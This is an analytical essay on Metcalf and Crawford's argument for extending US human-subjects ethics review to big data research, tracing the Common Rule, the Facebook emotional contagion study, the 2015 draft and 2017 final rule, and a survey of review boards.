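# Metcalf and Crawford on Human Subjects in Big Data Research, and the Effort to Extend Ethics Review to Data Science

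## How US research rules decided who was a human subject before 2016

A university researcher in the United States who wants to run an experiment on people, or read their medical records, normally has to submit the plan to an ethics committee, but one who downloads a public dataset about the same people normally does not. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argued that this difference rests on a mistaken idea of risk. They wrote that the federal rules measure the risk to a person by the kind of data a researcher obtains and how the researcher obtains it, not by what the researcher later does with it, such as joining it to other datasets until it exposes something nobody had published. The argument had practical importance because in September 2015 the government had proposed the first major revision of the rules in over two decades,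 and the draft would have removed most research on public data from ethics review entirely.

### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

The US rules on human subjects research, known as the Common Rule, grew out of medical scandals. The most notorious was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment from those who had the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of July 1974, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to work out the ethical principles behind research on people. In 1979 the commission published *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for the protection of human subjects of research*, usually called the Belmont Report, which named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The US Department of Health and Human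 Services (HHS) says that it and the Food and Drug Administration used the report as the foundation for revising their regulations in 1981. The rule is called "Common" because fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared text in 1991.

Institutional review boards, or IRBs, make the day-to-day decisions under the Common Rule. Each has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. A board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Because universities and hospitals mostly run their own boards, Metcalf and Crawford describe the system as self-regulation by researchers, who keep the privilege only as long as the public trusts them.

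The commission had to separate research from ordinary medical care before anyone could review it. The Belmont Report defined practice as what a doctor does solely for the good of a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation that it will work, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. The distinction depends on purpose, so the same injection can be practice or research. An activity that includes any element of research should be reviewed, even if it is also practice. Metcalf and Crawford interpret the distinction as a way of managing trust, because patients assume that a doctor is acting for them and need to know when the doctor also has another interest.

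The rules could also work badly. In one study of catheter infections in intensive care, doctors followed a checklist of already accepted practices, which Metcalf and Crawford say saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. Federal officials objected that the team was doing research without each patient's consent. A hospital that made the same changes without studying the results would have needed no review.

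### The legal test, step by step

Suppose that in 2015 a computer scientist at a state university downloads a million public posts from a social network, including usernames, and trains a program to guess the writers' political views. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2009), the text then in force, set a sequence of conditions.

The first concerned whether a federal department or agency conducted, supported or otherwise regulated the work as research. A private company spending its own money generally fell outside the rule, whatever it did to its users. Universities often went further than the law required. Data & Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data*, a 2015 briefing for a council on data ethics, notes that most institutions with regular federal funding sent all their researchers to the IRB, even those without a federal grant. So the computer scientist is probably covered,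 by law or by university policy.

The work also had to be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The Belmont Report defined research by the same purpose, and a project meant for publication easily meets this definition.

The project also had to involve a human subject, meaning a living individual about whom the investigator obtained either identifiable private information or data through intervention or interaction. Intervention included physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulating a person's environment for research. Interaction meant communication or personal contact, so downloading posts was neither intervention nor interaction.

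The remaining test was whether the information was both private and identifiable. Information was private if it concerned behaviour in a setting where the person could reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It was also private if the person had supplied it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It was identifiable if the investigator could readily tell whose it was. The posts may well be identifiable, but on the usual reading they are not private, so the project has no human subjects and the Common Rule does not apply to it, even though it is entirely about people.

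Research with human subjects could still be exempt. The rule listed six exempt categories, and the fourth covered the study of existing data, documents, records or specimens if either the sources were publicly available or the investigator recorded the information in a way that nobody could identify the subjects. Because either condition was enough, an investigator using public sources could keep the subjects' names.

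A study of a public dataset could therefore escape full review at two separate points. A study of the posts does so at the first, because nothing in them is private. The second applies if, for example, a thief has put a clinic's patient files online. A researcher who downloads them arguably does have human subjects, because the patients expected confidentiality and the files name them. But the files are now publicly available, so on the plain wording the study would be exempt. Neither project gets a full review, though someone may at least look at the second, since someone has to determine that a study is exempt.

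The exemption for surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour did not apply if the researcher recorded who the subjects were and disclosure could expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation. The exemption for existing data had no condition about harm. A sociologist who stood outside a bar and wrote down the names of the people going in might need review, but a colleague who took the same names from a public file would not. Metcalf and Crawford's complaint fits the exemption for existing data much better than the one for surveys and observation.

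The regulations did not specify who could declare a study exempt. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) confirmed this in its *Exempt Research Determination Frequently Asked Questions*, and recommended that institutions not let investigators decide alone, because of the conflict of interest. Some agencies were stricter. The Veterans Health Administration's *Guidance on Exempt Research Determination* (2014) required investigators to submit the project to an IRB for the decision. Later writers sometimes mistake the stricter rule for the general one. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, write that an IRB must certify every exemption, which is common practice but more than OHRP asks. The word "exempt" was also slightly misleading in practice. Data & Society describes researchers filing an application with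 the IRB that set out the risks, a consent form and a data protection plan, just to learn that they were exempt.

When a study did reach a board, the rules also limited which risks the board could consider. Section 111(a)(2) required the board to find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the importance of the knowledge the study might produce. But the board was not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks. If a study developed a method for inferring illness from shopping records, the board could consider whether the records might leak, but not what insurers might later do with the method, to the subjects or to anyone else. The provision is lopsided because it let boards weigh the value of new knowledge but not the long-range damage from using it.

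### Why computer scientists seldom met a review board

Data science rarely came before IRBs, partly because work on public or anonymised data rarely met the test above, and partly out of habit. Metcalf and Crawford point out that most basic research in computer science, applied mathematics and statistics had only distant contact with data about people. Researchers in these fields saw themselves as studying systems and mathematics, and treated human records as material for testing systems. IRBs, whose expertise lay in medical and psychological experiments, largely accepted that view. When data science did come before them, both the boards and the researchers were confused.

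Data & Society adds that technical safeguards such as removing names seemed to separate a record sufficiently from the person's daily life, even though other researchers had already shown how to identify people by linking databases.

Social scientists fought the first drafts of the regulations, which treated a sociologist's interview like a medical experiment. One of the concessions they won was the exempt category in the 1981 version. Data scientists later benefited from this category, though they had not taken part in the dispute.

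Computing research remained distant from ethics review even when it dealt with people directly. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers on language processing from 2015 to 2020 that used crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks such as labelling text. Only 14 of the papers mentioned IRB review or an exemption. Some of the other teams may have gone to a board without reporting it, and in many of the studies it is unclear whether the workers were human subjects. In human-computer interaction, however, researchers commonly sought IRB review.

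### The Facebook emotional contagion study

In June 2014 the gap in coverage became a public controversy. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, none of whom knew about it. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student there. They wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from what their friends write, without seeing them in person.

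The experiment ran for one week in January 2012. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook then hid some of friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their negative posts from another group. It hid them only in the News Feed, the main page where people see friends' posts, and they stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user viewed the feed. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a comparable share of posts at random. The researchers measured the share of positive and negative words in the posts users then wrote, which contained over 122 million words.

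The effects were real but tiny. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these shifts was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The researchers argued that at Facebook's scale even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they had counted words and had not measured anyone's mood directly.

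*Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two main complaints about the Facebook experiment: users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms, and no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. The researchers had written that agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy amounted to informed consent. That defence was weak even if agreeing to a policy counts as consent, since *Forbes* reported that Facebook added permission for "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. The report appears in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014), a list of documents kept by the law professor James Grimmelmann.

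Cornell's IRB determined that the project "did not fall under Cornell's Human Research Protection Program" because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The study's authors had told the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), about this determination, and Cornell confirmed it. Metcalf and Crawford instead write that the IRB approved Hancock's part because the dataset was "pre-existing" when he joined, which they take from public remarks by Susan Fiske, who edited the article for PNAS. The IRB's decision was about jurisdiction. No board weighed the risks to users and accepted them, as approval would have required.

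It is also doubtful that the data were "pre-existing". Fiske told Retraction Watch only that they had "presumably" existed by the time the researchers went to the IRB. According to Cornell's statement of 30 June 2014, quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, Hancock and Guillory only took part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped to prepare the paper, and had no access to user data. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with analysing the data, while Kramer wrote on Facebook that he had designed the experiment himself. These accounts conflict. If the Cornell researchers did help with the design, they joined before there was any data and had a hand in manipulating people's environment for research purposes, which the Common Rule defined as an intervention. The case for a review at Cornell would then have been much stronger.

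Cornell's first press release named the Army Research Office, part of the Defense Department, among the funders of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. Because the department had signed the Common Rule, its funding would have brought the experiment under the rule. Cornell then corrected the release, and Facebook said it had paid for everything itself, according to Transcend's *Facebook Denies Emotion Contagion Study Had Government and Military Ties* (2014).

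PNAS did not retract the paper. In July its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might have collected the data in ways not fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. That month, Grimmelmann and a fellow law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, took the matter to federal research officials and the Federal Trade Commission. In October Facebook announced a new research policy that included an internal review process.

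## The 2016 argument that risk depends on what is done with data

Less than a year after Facebook announced its research policy, HHS and fifteen other federal departments and agencies published their draft revision of the Common Rule. Metcalf and Crawford liked much of it, but they objected to how it treated public data. The draft was meant to match the amount of review to the risk, which social scientists had wanted for decades, and it gave IRBs clearer guidance.

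### From exempt to excluded

The draft, published in the Federal Register (2015), created a category called "excluded" for eleven kinds of activity, from journalism to intelligence surveillance. Under the old rule, someone at the university usually decided whether a study was exempt. An excluded study would have needed no decision, form or record. Researchers would have judged for themselves whether their work qualified, and HHS admitted that it had no plan for cases where collaborators disagreed. HHS still expected researchers to follow the Belmont principles, but nobody would have checked whether they did.

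The exclusion that mattered most to data science was a rewritten version of the old exemption for existing data. It covered information that had been or would be collected for a purpose other than the proposed study. A project could qualify by using publicly available sources. It could also qualify if the researchers recorded the information so that nobody could identify the subjects, and did not contact them, re-identify them or do any analysis that could create identifiable private information. HHS reasoned that if information is already public, "any risk it may include exists already", so review would add paperwork without adding protection. But it asked the public whether to narrow the exclusion or turn it back into an exemption.

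Metcalf and Crawford conflate the two routes when they write that a study of public data also had to avoid re-identifying anyone. In the draft regulation, that condition applied only to the second route, so a researcher using public sources could set out to identify people and still be excluded. The mistake makes their case look weaker than it was. It also hides a complication for their claim that the rules ignored what researchers do with data. HHS had recognized that analysis could create new private information and had written a condition about it, but only for data that was not public.

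### Why linking matters

The *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*, from the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, says the old assumption was reasonable in its day. If the harm lies in disclosure, a researcher who reads information that is already public adds no harm. The council was a group of academics with funding from the National Science Foundation, and both Metcalf and Crawford signed the letter.

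This reasoning fails when datasets are linked. Metcalf and Crawford point out that the premise of Big Data analysis is that old measurements can keep yielding new, unanticipated knowledge. A list of addresses and a map of someone's movements may each be harmless, but together they show where that person sleeps. The harm comes from the combination, which did not exist when either dataset became public, so a dataset's public status is poor evidence of how risky a study of it will be.

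In its letter, the council also noted that the draft applied "public" to datasets that anyone could get, and "private" to information that a person could reasonably expect others not to see. A public dataset can therefore be full of private information, and these are the datasets that data scientists most want.

This argument shows that research is not harmless just because its data are public. It does not show that research on public data is usually dangerous, and the council did not think it was. The council wrote that two projects using the same methods could carry "zero risk or enormous risk". According to a footnote to the letter, relatively little empirical research had measured the risk to any individual user. The argument therefore supports having some way to tell risky projects from safe ones, which is a more modest proposal than reviewing every project.

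Metcalf and Crawford say the rules leave out research that is about humans but is not human-subjects research, a distinction that makes sense only because "human subject" is a legal term. They borrow a similar phrase, "research that is not research", from the medical researcher John Ioannidis. They use it for work that people treat as a powerful source of insight into human lives but as inconsequential when they assess possible harms.

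### One project under the 2015 draft

To show how this happens, Metcalf and Crawford drew a decision tree for deciding whether the Common Rule covers a data science project. They also imagined a project that the rule would not cover, which connects a person's accounts on several social networks and analyses the language in them. This could reveal the person's political views, sexual orientation or immigration status. A university team with a federal grant might do this using only public posts.

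As with the downloaded posts, this research is federally funded and involves no interaction or intervention. Because the posts are public, it would probably have had no human subjects under the old rule.

The 2015 draft was stricter at this last step. It widened the definition of a human subject to include someone about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information. A named person's probable immigration status seems likely to qualify, but this isn't certain, because a guess from public posts is neither unobserved behaviour nor a fact given in confidence.

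Even if the people in the study were human subjects, the project would have been excluded from review simply because the posts came from public sources. The new word "generates" could have extended review to the kind of harm that worried Metcalf and Crawford, but the exclusion prevented this.

If the team also obtained posts that users had shared only with friends, it could not use the public-source route. It could not use the second route either, because the project aims to infer private facts about identifiable people. The project could still have been exempt under another new category, for identifiable information collected for non-research purposes. That category required that users had been told beforehand that their information might be used in research, and that the information be used only for the specific study. The team would have had to follow privacy safeguards that HHS had not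 yet written, but it could have determined for itself that the project was exempt by filling in an official decision tool. The council objected that a line buried in a service's terms might count as notice.

The old rule seldom required full review of a project on public posts, so the draft would have taken away less than the paper's tone suggests. But it would have removed the chance that someone other than the researcher would look at the project.

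### Banksy, the taxis and the bank

Metcalf and Crawford open with a 2016 attempt to identify Banksy, the pseudonymous British street artist. The researchers used geographic profiling, a statistical technique that investigators developed for serial crimes such as rape and murder. They started with a man the *Daily Mail* had already named as Banksy. They searched electoral rolls for his and his wife's former addresses, added places where he had probably gone to school and played football, and compared these with the locations of Banksy's works in London and Bristol. They tested no other suspect, but argued that the results supported the newspaper's claim. They also suggested that the method could help find terrorists early, because terrorists often commit minor acts such as graffiti.

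In an "ethical note" at the end of the paper, the researchers wrote that they respected the man's privacy and had "thus only used data in the public domain". Metcalf and Crawford find it hard to see how tracking a man and his family respects their privacy, and they leave his name out of their own article. The case is good evidence that researchers treat "public" as a synonym for "harmless". It is less clear evidence of harm, since a national newspaper had already published the name and a test with one suspect cannot add much certainty. Metcalf and Crawford concede that it was not a large-scale data study.

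It also creates a problem for their remedy. The researchers told Metcalf that an independent ethics board had reviewed the work. Metcalf and Crawford could not see the board's decision, but they think the board probably let the study go ahead because the data were public. If so, the review did not help, because a board that judges risk by whether data are public will approve the same studies that the old rule exempts.

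The second case involves New York taxis. In 2013 the city's Taxi & Limousine Commission released records of 173 million rides, with the time and place of each pickup and drop-off, the fare and the tip. The council says a programmer got the records through a freedom of information request. The commission had hashed the drivers' medallion numbers, replacing each with a scrambled code, but people soon reversed the codes. They could then work out a driver's annual income and infer his home address. A data scientist at the company Neustar combined the ride records with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors' trips around the city, and used drop-off points to predict where visitors to strip clubs lived. Someone else guessed which drivers were devout Muslims by looking for cabs that stopped at prayer times.

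Metcalf and Crawford admit that the case is arguably one of "open data gone wrong", and that proper hashing might have made the records much harder to de-anonymise. They concede too much, because better hashing would have protected only the drivers, whose numbers were in the file. The Neustar analyst found passengers from times and places alone, which makes them the better illustration of the danger of linking. The inference about religion is the weakest, because a driver can stop at a given hour for many reasons.

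A city agency released the taxi data, and the best-known analysis of it came from a company. An IRB would normally have had no authority over either. The case supports the claim that public data can be dangerous, but it gives little reason to think university review would have prevented the damage.

In the third case, Brazilian researchers matched data from a financial institution with Twitter profiles from one region. They found that people with similar access to credit clustered together, socially and geographically, and noted that lenders could use this to judge applicants by their relationships. Metcalf and Crawford ask whether Twitter users should now expect their activity to affect their chances of a loan, and whether the correlation might be spurious and hurt people anyway. They also say the same research could help detect discrimination in lending.

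Metcalf and Crawford present this as research on publicly available data, but a financial institution's customer records don't clearly qualify. They also don't report that anyone lost a loan. But a lender could apply the finding to people who were never in the dataset, and the harm would then fall on them. Under the Common Rule, boards were not supposed to count this kind of long-range effect.

The three cases establish that sensitive inferences from innocuous records are feasible, and in the taxi case easy. None of them is an American university study of public data that escaped review and demonstrably harmed someone, which would have been the most direct evidence against the exclusion.

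### What the authors take from the history of IRBs

Other researchers had complained before data scientists did that the rules did not fit their work. Metcalf and Crawford cite a 1979 article by Troy Duster and colleagues about a field study of racial discrimination in housing. If the researchers had needed consent from every landlord, as in a medical trial, they could hardly have caught any landlord discriminating. The consent rule was meant to protect vulnerable people, but here it would have shielded the landlords who mistreated them. Later, ethnographers complained that IRBs put their sources' confidentiality at risk, and some internet researchers argued that they were studying texts, not people, and should be treated like historians.

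Metcalf and Crawford accept much of this. They use the catheter checklist study as an example of how badly the distinction between research and practice can work. The 2015 draft tried to fix this with an example that also involved catheter infections. It would exclude a trial of whether training made staff follow an accepted practice more often, but not a study of how well the practice itself prevented infections. The checklist study might still have needed review because its team measured patient outcomes.

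The line between research and practice is even harder to draw in data science. A doctor treating a patient can stop and announce that research is beginning, but a company that adjusts its product every day based on user data is doing research and running its business at the same time. Metcalf and Crawford therefore conclude that the distinction cannot be used to decide when data science needs ethics review.

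Metcalf and Crawford argue that ethics codes, which usually follow a scandal, deter bad behaviour and also give a profession the moral authority to regulate itself. Medical researchers accepted rules, often grudgingly, and in return the public let them continue to experiment on people. Unlike many of the critics, Metcalf and Crawford therefore think data scientists should worry less about whether medical rules fit and more about how to earn the same permission. This reading is plausible, but they offer no evidence that IRBs, rather than medicine's successes, sustain public trust.

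### The case against more review

Critics of IRBs saw the draft as overdue. Social Science Space (2015) published an argument that the IRB system had obstructed innovation, created "no-go areas of ignorance" and treated research participants like children. COGR (2015), an association of research universities, disliked other parts of the draft but said there was consensus on a list of excluded research.

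A National Academies committee had made a more detailed case in the National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014). The Association for Psychological Science's *Panel Calls for Explicit Rules on Human Subjects Research* identifies the committee's chair as Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the Facebook paper for PNAS. The committee recommended that research using only public information count as "not human-subjects research", even if the information identified people, as long as those people had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Its examples included coding the content of public Facebook pages, using court records and watching how people tip in restaurants.

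The committee's reasons were partly legal, since such research involves no contact with anyone and the information is not private. Its practical argument was that a 2011 review had found IRBs inconsistent, inefficient and burdensome, and had found no studies of whether they protected the people in research. This is a serious objection to giving IRBs more work. The committee also observed that marketers and credit firms already used personal data in ways that had changed the risks of everyday life. This could suggest that researchers add little risk. It also means that researchers may do more without special review as companies exploit people's data more, because the Common Rule measures "minimal risk" against the risks of daily life.

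Metcalf and Crawford reply that the recommendation is hard to reconcile with the committee's own account of how unpredictable data research had become. They are right about this tension. The National Research Council quoted internet researchers who held that a clear split between public and private no longer existed in everyday practice, yet it based a rule on that split. But when the council called re-identification through linking "very rare", it was discussing research files that an agency or archive had stripped of identities and certified for public use, which were very different from the taxi records.

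Metcalf and Crawford say in a note that the 2014 recommendation and the 2015 draft amount to the same thing, but the two differed in an important way. The draft's only test was whether the source was public. For large new datasets, the committee's 2014 recommendation also required that people have "no reasonable belief" that the data revealed their private behaviour. Read literally, this condition would allow the social media project it appears to guard against, because someone who has no idea that her posts reveal her sexual orientation has no such belief.

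Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, raised a different objection. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users version A of a product and others version B, then compares the results. People tend to find this more suspicious than giving everyone A without testing it, which Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, called the "A/B illusion". She considers this reaction a mistake because most new products and policies never go through a safety trial. She argues that the responsible course is to test them continually, and that testing is sometimes a duty. She told Nautilus that nobody demanded a federal investigation of Facebook for launching its platform, but people "freaked out" once it randomised what users saw.

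Metcalf and Crawford agree with Meyer that the division between research and practice fits such experiments poorly. But they argue that this is a reason to find better rules rather than reject them, because the field's success depends on standards of trust and accountability that people can see and enforce.

That does not really answer her. If a company may impose A on everyone without review, there must be a reason why comparing A with B should require permission. Public trust does not supply one, since the public's distrust may itself be the illusion. Reviewing only the tests could also teach companies to keep quiet about them. Metcalf, Keller and boyd, in *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, the council's white paper, acknowledge that the main difference between the Facebook study and ordinary industry practice was that its results were published.

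Meyer's objection, however, applies only to experiments, where there is an untested A to compare with B. The Banksy study had no A, because nobody would have been mapping that man's old addresses against Bristol's graffiti if the researchers had not done it. The A/B illusion therefore weakens Metcalf and Crawford's use of the Facebook case but not their argument about public data.

### What Metcalf and Crawford asked for

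Above all, Metcalf and Crawford wanted the Common Rule to recognise that even anonymous, public datasets can cause harm, depending on how people use them. They wrote that the best way to deal with this in universities "remains the IRB". They wanted industry to commit more seriously to review, and pointed to existing proposals for internal committees and outside reviewers. They also asked scholars in critical data studies, a field that examines the politics and history of data, to develop a theory of the "data subject" that explains who the people in a dataset are and what researchers owe them.

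Metcalf and Crawford's colleagues on the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society did not all agree about IRBs. The Council told HHS that some members thought data science outside biomedicine should mostly fall outside the Common Rule because the rule was a poor fit. Others wanted research on public datasets to be exempt instead of excluded. They agreed only that HHS should not justify either choice by declaring public data low-risk. Metcalf was the lead author of the white paper, which calls university IRBs "cumbersome" and stresses that the rules stop them from considering harm to society. It suggests adding IRB members who know data science and trying other kinds of review.

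Privacy groups shared some of the council's worries. The World Privacy Forum (2016) thought the draft handled the risks of disclosure better than the old rule but was still "extremely narrow". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2016) complained that the draft repeatedly put research interests ahead of people's privacy. Another National Academies committee went further and urged the government to withdraw the draft, as *Proposed Common Rule revisions should be withdrawn* reports. The committee also asked for guidance on applying ethical principles to big data.

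Metcalf and Crawford did not say what should trigger a review. They asked whether a prediction about someone is an "intervention", and whether joining public records creates a new kind of data, but answered neither question. If both answers are yes, a large share of social science and computer science would go to IRBs. The council came closer to a workable trigger when it noted that, if research on public data were exempt, the official decision tool could at least include a question about the risks of linking datasets. Another possible trigger was the condition in HHS's draft against analysis that could create identifiable private information. If that condition had also applied to public sources, the social media project would have needed review, but most studies of public records would not.

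The timing of review is a harder problem because an IRB normally examines a plan before the work starts, and the paper's central claim is that nobody can reliably predict what a combination of datasets will reveal. The white paper proposes ethical assessment throughout a project but doesn't work out who would do it or when they could stop the work.

No one had a measure of harm, either. Metcalf and Crawford want review to rest on an empirical assessment of risk, but they accept that the methods for making one were still in development. The white paper lists what was missing, including a way to weigh a very small risk to each person in a study of an enormous number of people, and a way to account for future datasets that someone may link to the ones a researcher shares today.

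## The final rule of 2017 and what PERVADE found

On 19 January 2017 HHS and the other agencies published the final rule without the category of "excluded" research, which had most alarmed Metcalf and Crawford. HHS wrote that it had dropped the category in response to public comments and gone back to the structure of the old rule. Some activities on the draft's list, including journalism and intelligence work, were now "deemed not to be research". Others, including research on public data, became exempt. The agencies then delayed the rule twice, so most institutions did not have to comply until 21 January 2019.

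Some members of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society had wanted this change. It matters because an exemption, unlike an exclusion, requires someone to decide that it applies. The agencies also dropped the official tool that would have let researchers make that decision themselves, so a university that sends every study to its IRB office can keep doing so.

The agencies also dropped the proposed exemption for identifiable data that people had been told might be used in research. They said in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) that they had dropped or rewritten every proposal that, like this exemption, relied on standards nobody had yet proposed. Without it, the final rule was stricter than the draft for the social media project that Metcalf and Crawford imagined, if the team also used posts shared only with friends. The team would normally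 need either IRB review or a more limited review along with users' "broad consent" to unspecified future research.

### Public data under the final rule

Section 104(d)(4)(i) exempts secondary research on identifiable private information if the information is publicly available. HHS's examples include archives in a public library, government records that anyone can request, and data that a company gives to anyone who asks or pays a fee. Information can therefore count as public even if hardly anyone has seen it.

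The exemption is wider in one respect than the old one, which covered only data that already existed when a researcher proposed the study. It now also covers data collected later, as long as someone collects them for a purpose unrelated to the study. For example, a researcher can plan to download next year's public posts as people write them.

HHS also changed its justification. In 2015 it had argued that any risk in public information "exists already". In 2017 it wrote that for research on such information, IRB review "would not reduce the risk". The newer claim could be true even if research adds risk, so Metcalf and Crawford's point about linking datasets is a weaker objection to it. But the claim is not obviously true, since a board could ask a team to delete usernames, leave two datasets unlinked or keep its predictions about named people out of the published data. HHS gave no evidence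 that such conditions would not reduce risk.

The rule still treats surveys more cautiously than public data. If a researcher asks people about their sexual orientation and records their names, an IRB must now at least check that the privacy protections are adequate.

### Whether an inference makes someone a human subject

The agencies kept the draft's wider definition of a human subject, which includes a living person about whom a researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information. Most of these verbs changed little because, as *FAQs from Applicants* records, OHRP already interpreted "obtaining" to include using, studying or analysing information that the researcher held. "Generates" is new, and Kaushik and colleagues interpret the definition as covering research that produces private information from datasets that may not have contained any.

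HHS reasoned similarly about identification. A researcher who holds data that some technique could make identifiable does not have identifiable private information unless they apply the technique. This is close to what Metcalf and Crawford wanted, because the legal status of the work depends on what the researcher does with the data.

It is less clear whether the public-data exemption then releases the same work from review. Under the 2015 draft, the social media project did not need review because its sources were public. The final text instead requires the identifiable private information itself to be public. Even if a woman's posts are public, a prediction that she is gay is not, at least until the researchers publish it. HHS also described the exemption as covering information collected or generated for some purpose other than the proposed study, whereas this team would generate its predictions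 for its own study. Read this way, the exemption does not cover the project.

A board could also defend the opposite reading, because HHS did not mention inferences when it explained the exemption, and its view that review would not reduce the risk suggests that it wanted such studies left alone. The older doubt about whether a guess based on public posts counts as private information also remains.

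Two smaller changes made the rule looser. Under the draft, researchers who used non-public data without recording identifiers could not do any analysis that could create identifiable private information. The final exemption only bars them from contacting or re-identifying people. The agencies also excluded biography, journalism and similar work about specific individuals from the definition of research, because the ethical duty in such work is to portray people accurately, not necessarily to protect them from scrutiny. An American team that only wanted to unmask Banksy might claim to be writing biography. The researchers who did the Banksy study would have found this harder to argue, because they also promoted their method as a way to find terrorists.

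### The rule since 2017

HHS recognised that new techniques could make its definition of "identifiable" out of date. The regulation, as reproduced in UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, requires the agencies to re-examine the term within one year and then at least every four years, with help from experts in data matching and re-identification. They must also assess which techniques can turn anonymous material into identifiable private information. HHS expected whole genome sequencing to be one of the first candidates for a list of such techniques. Using a listed technique might then require consent or an IRB's waiver. But HHS wrote that nobody had shown a specific problem with the existing definition, and that the main result of these reviews might be occasional guidance.

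At least two re-examinations should have taken place by late 2026, but there is little sign of either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), updated in April, describes the duty to re-examine but mentions no result. It lists identifiability as an open issue because AI and other new technologies are making re-identification easier. It also raises the question of whether the rule should apply when developers use people's private information in secondary research to build AI applications.

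OHRP, the office responsible for the rule, has lost much of its capacity. Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that its director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. Klote had arranged for a new staff member to study whether provisions of the revised rule worked, since many were based on expert opinion. She was also adapting a Department of Veterans Affairs online tool that helps determine whether a project is research and whether it is exempt. She said work on the tool stopped because she "was the branching logic" it relied on.

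The rule's text has not changed since the 2018 amendments that delayed it. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS says it is considering a revision that would, among other things, expand exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities". In July 2026, the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities listed the plan at the proposed-rule stage in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary*. The plan had not reached White House review by late October, when the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 173 pending items, none of them a revision of the Common Rule. HHS has not said whether "low-risk" would include more work on public data, but the plan would reduce review, the opposite of what Metcalf and Crawford asked for.

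### PERVADE's survey of review boards

In 2016 Metcalf and Crawford had little evidence about how IRBs handled data science. Metcalf then joined a project to gather some. Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research (PERVADE) began in 2016 and won a $3 million grant from the National Science Foundation in August 2017. Metcalf was the investigator at Data & Society, one of its six institutions. The team used "pervasive data" to mean rich personal information that people generate through digital interaction and that researchers can analyse by computer. It planned to study four groups: researchers, users, platforms and regulators, including IRBs.

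For *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, Zimmer and Chapman (2020) surveyed members of US review boards online from November 2018 to July 2019. They kept the 77 responses that covered at least one of eleven imaginary research projects. Of these, 64 came from people at colleges or universities, about half of them at major research universities.

About 70% of respondents said their institution gave board members no specific training on the ethics of pervasive data. Of the 59 who answered a question about checklists or guidelines for such studies, 54 said their board had none. Most relied on the Common Rule and the Belmont Report, and only three used the Menlo Report, which is about research on information technology. In the previous year, 47 respondents had received protocols for such studies from the social sciences, and 24 had received them from computer science or engineering.

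Only 25% agreed that their board's members were well versed in the technical side of pervasive data, compared with 47% for the ethical side. Zimmer and Chapman warn that this gap could lead to overconfidence. Their warning is reasonable if Metcalf and Crawford are right about the risks of linking datasets, because a board member who does not know what two datasets can reveal together will have trouble judging those risks.

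Respondents predicted how their board would classify each imaginary project. "Expedited" review allows one or more experienced members to review a study without convening the whole board. The table shows four of the projects. Researchers would not have told users about any of them.

| Project | Not human subjects research | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: scrape newspaper comments with usernames to predict elections, against the site's terms | 27.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
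| Scenario 2: scrape public tweets without identifiers to predict individuals' risky drug use | 40.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Scenario 7: study a political event with another researcher's collection of public tweets, after steps to de-identify them | 56.5% | 28.3% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Scenario 9: scrape dating-site photos through a fake profile, against the site's terms, to predict sexual preference or behaviour | 6.5% | 4.3% | 21.7% | 67.4% |

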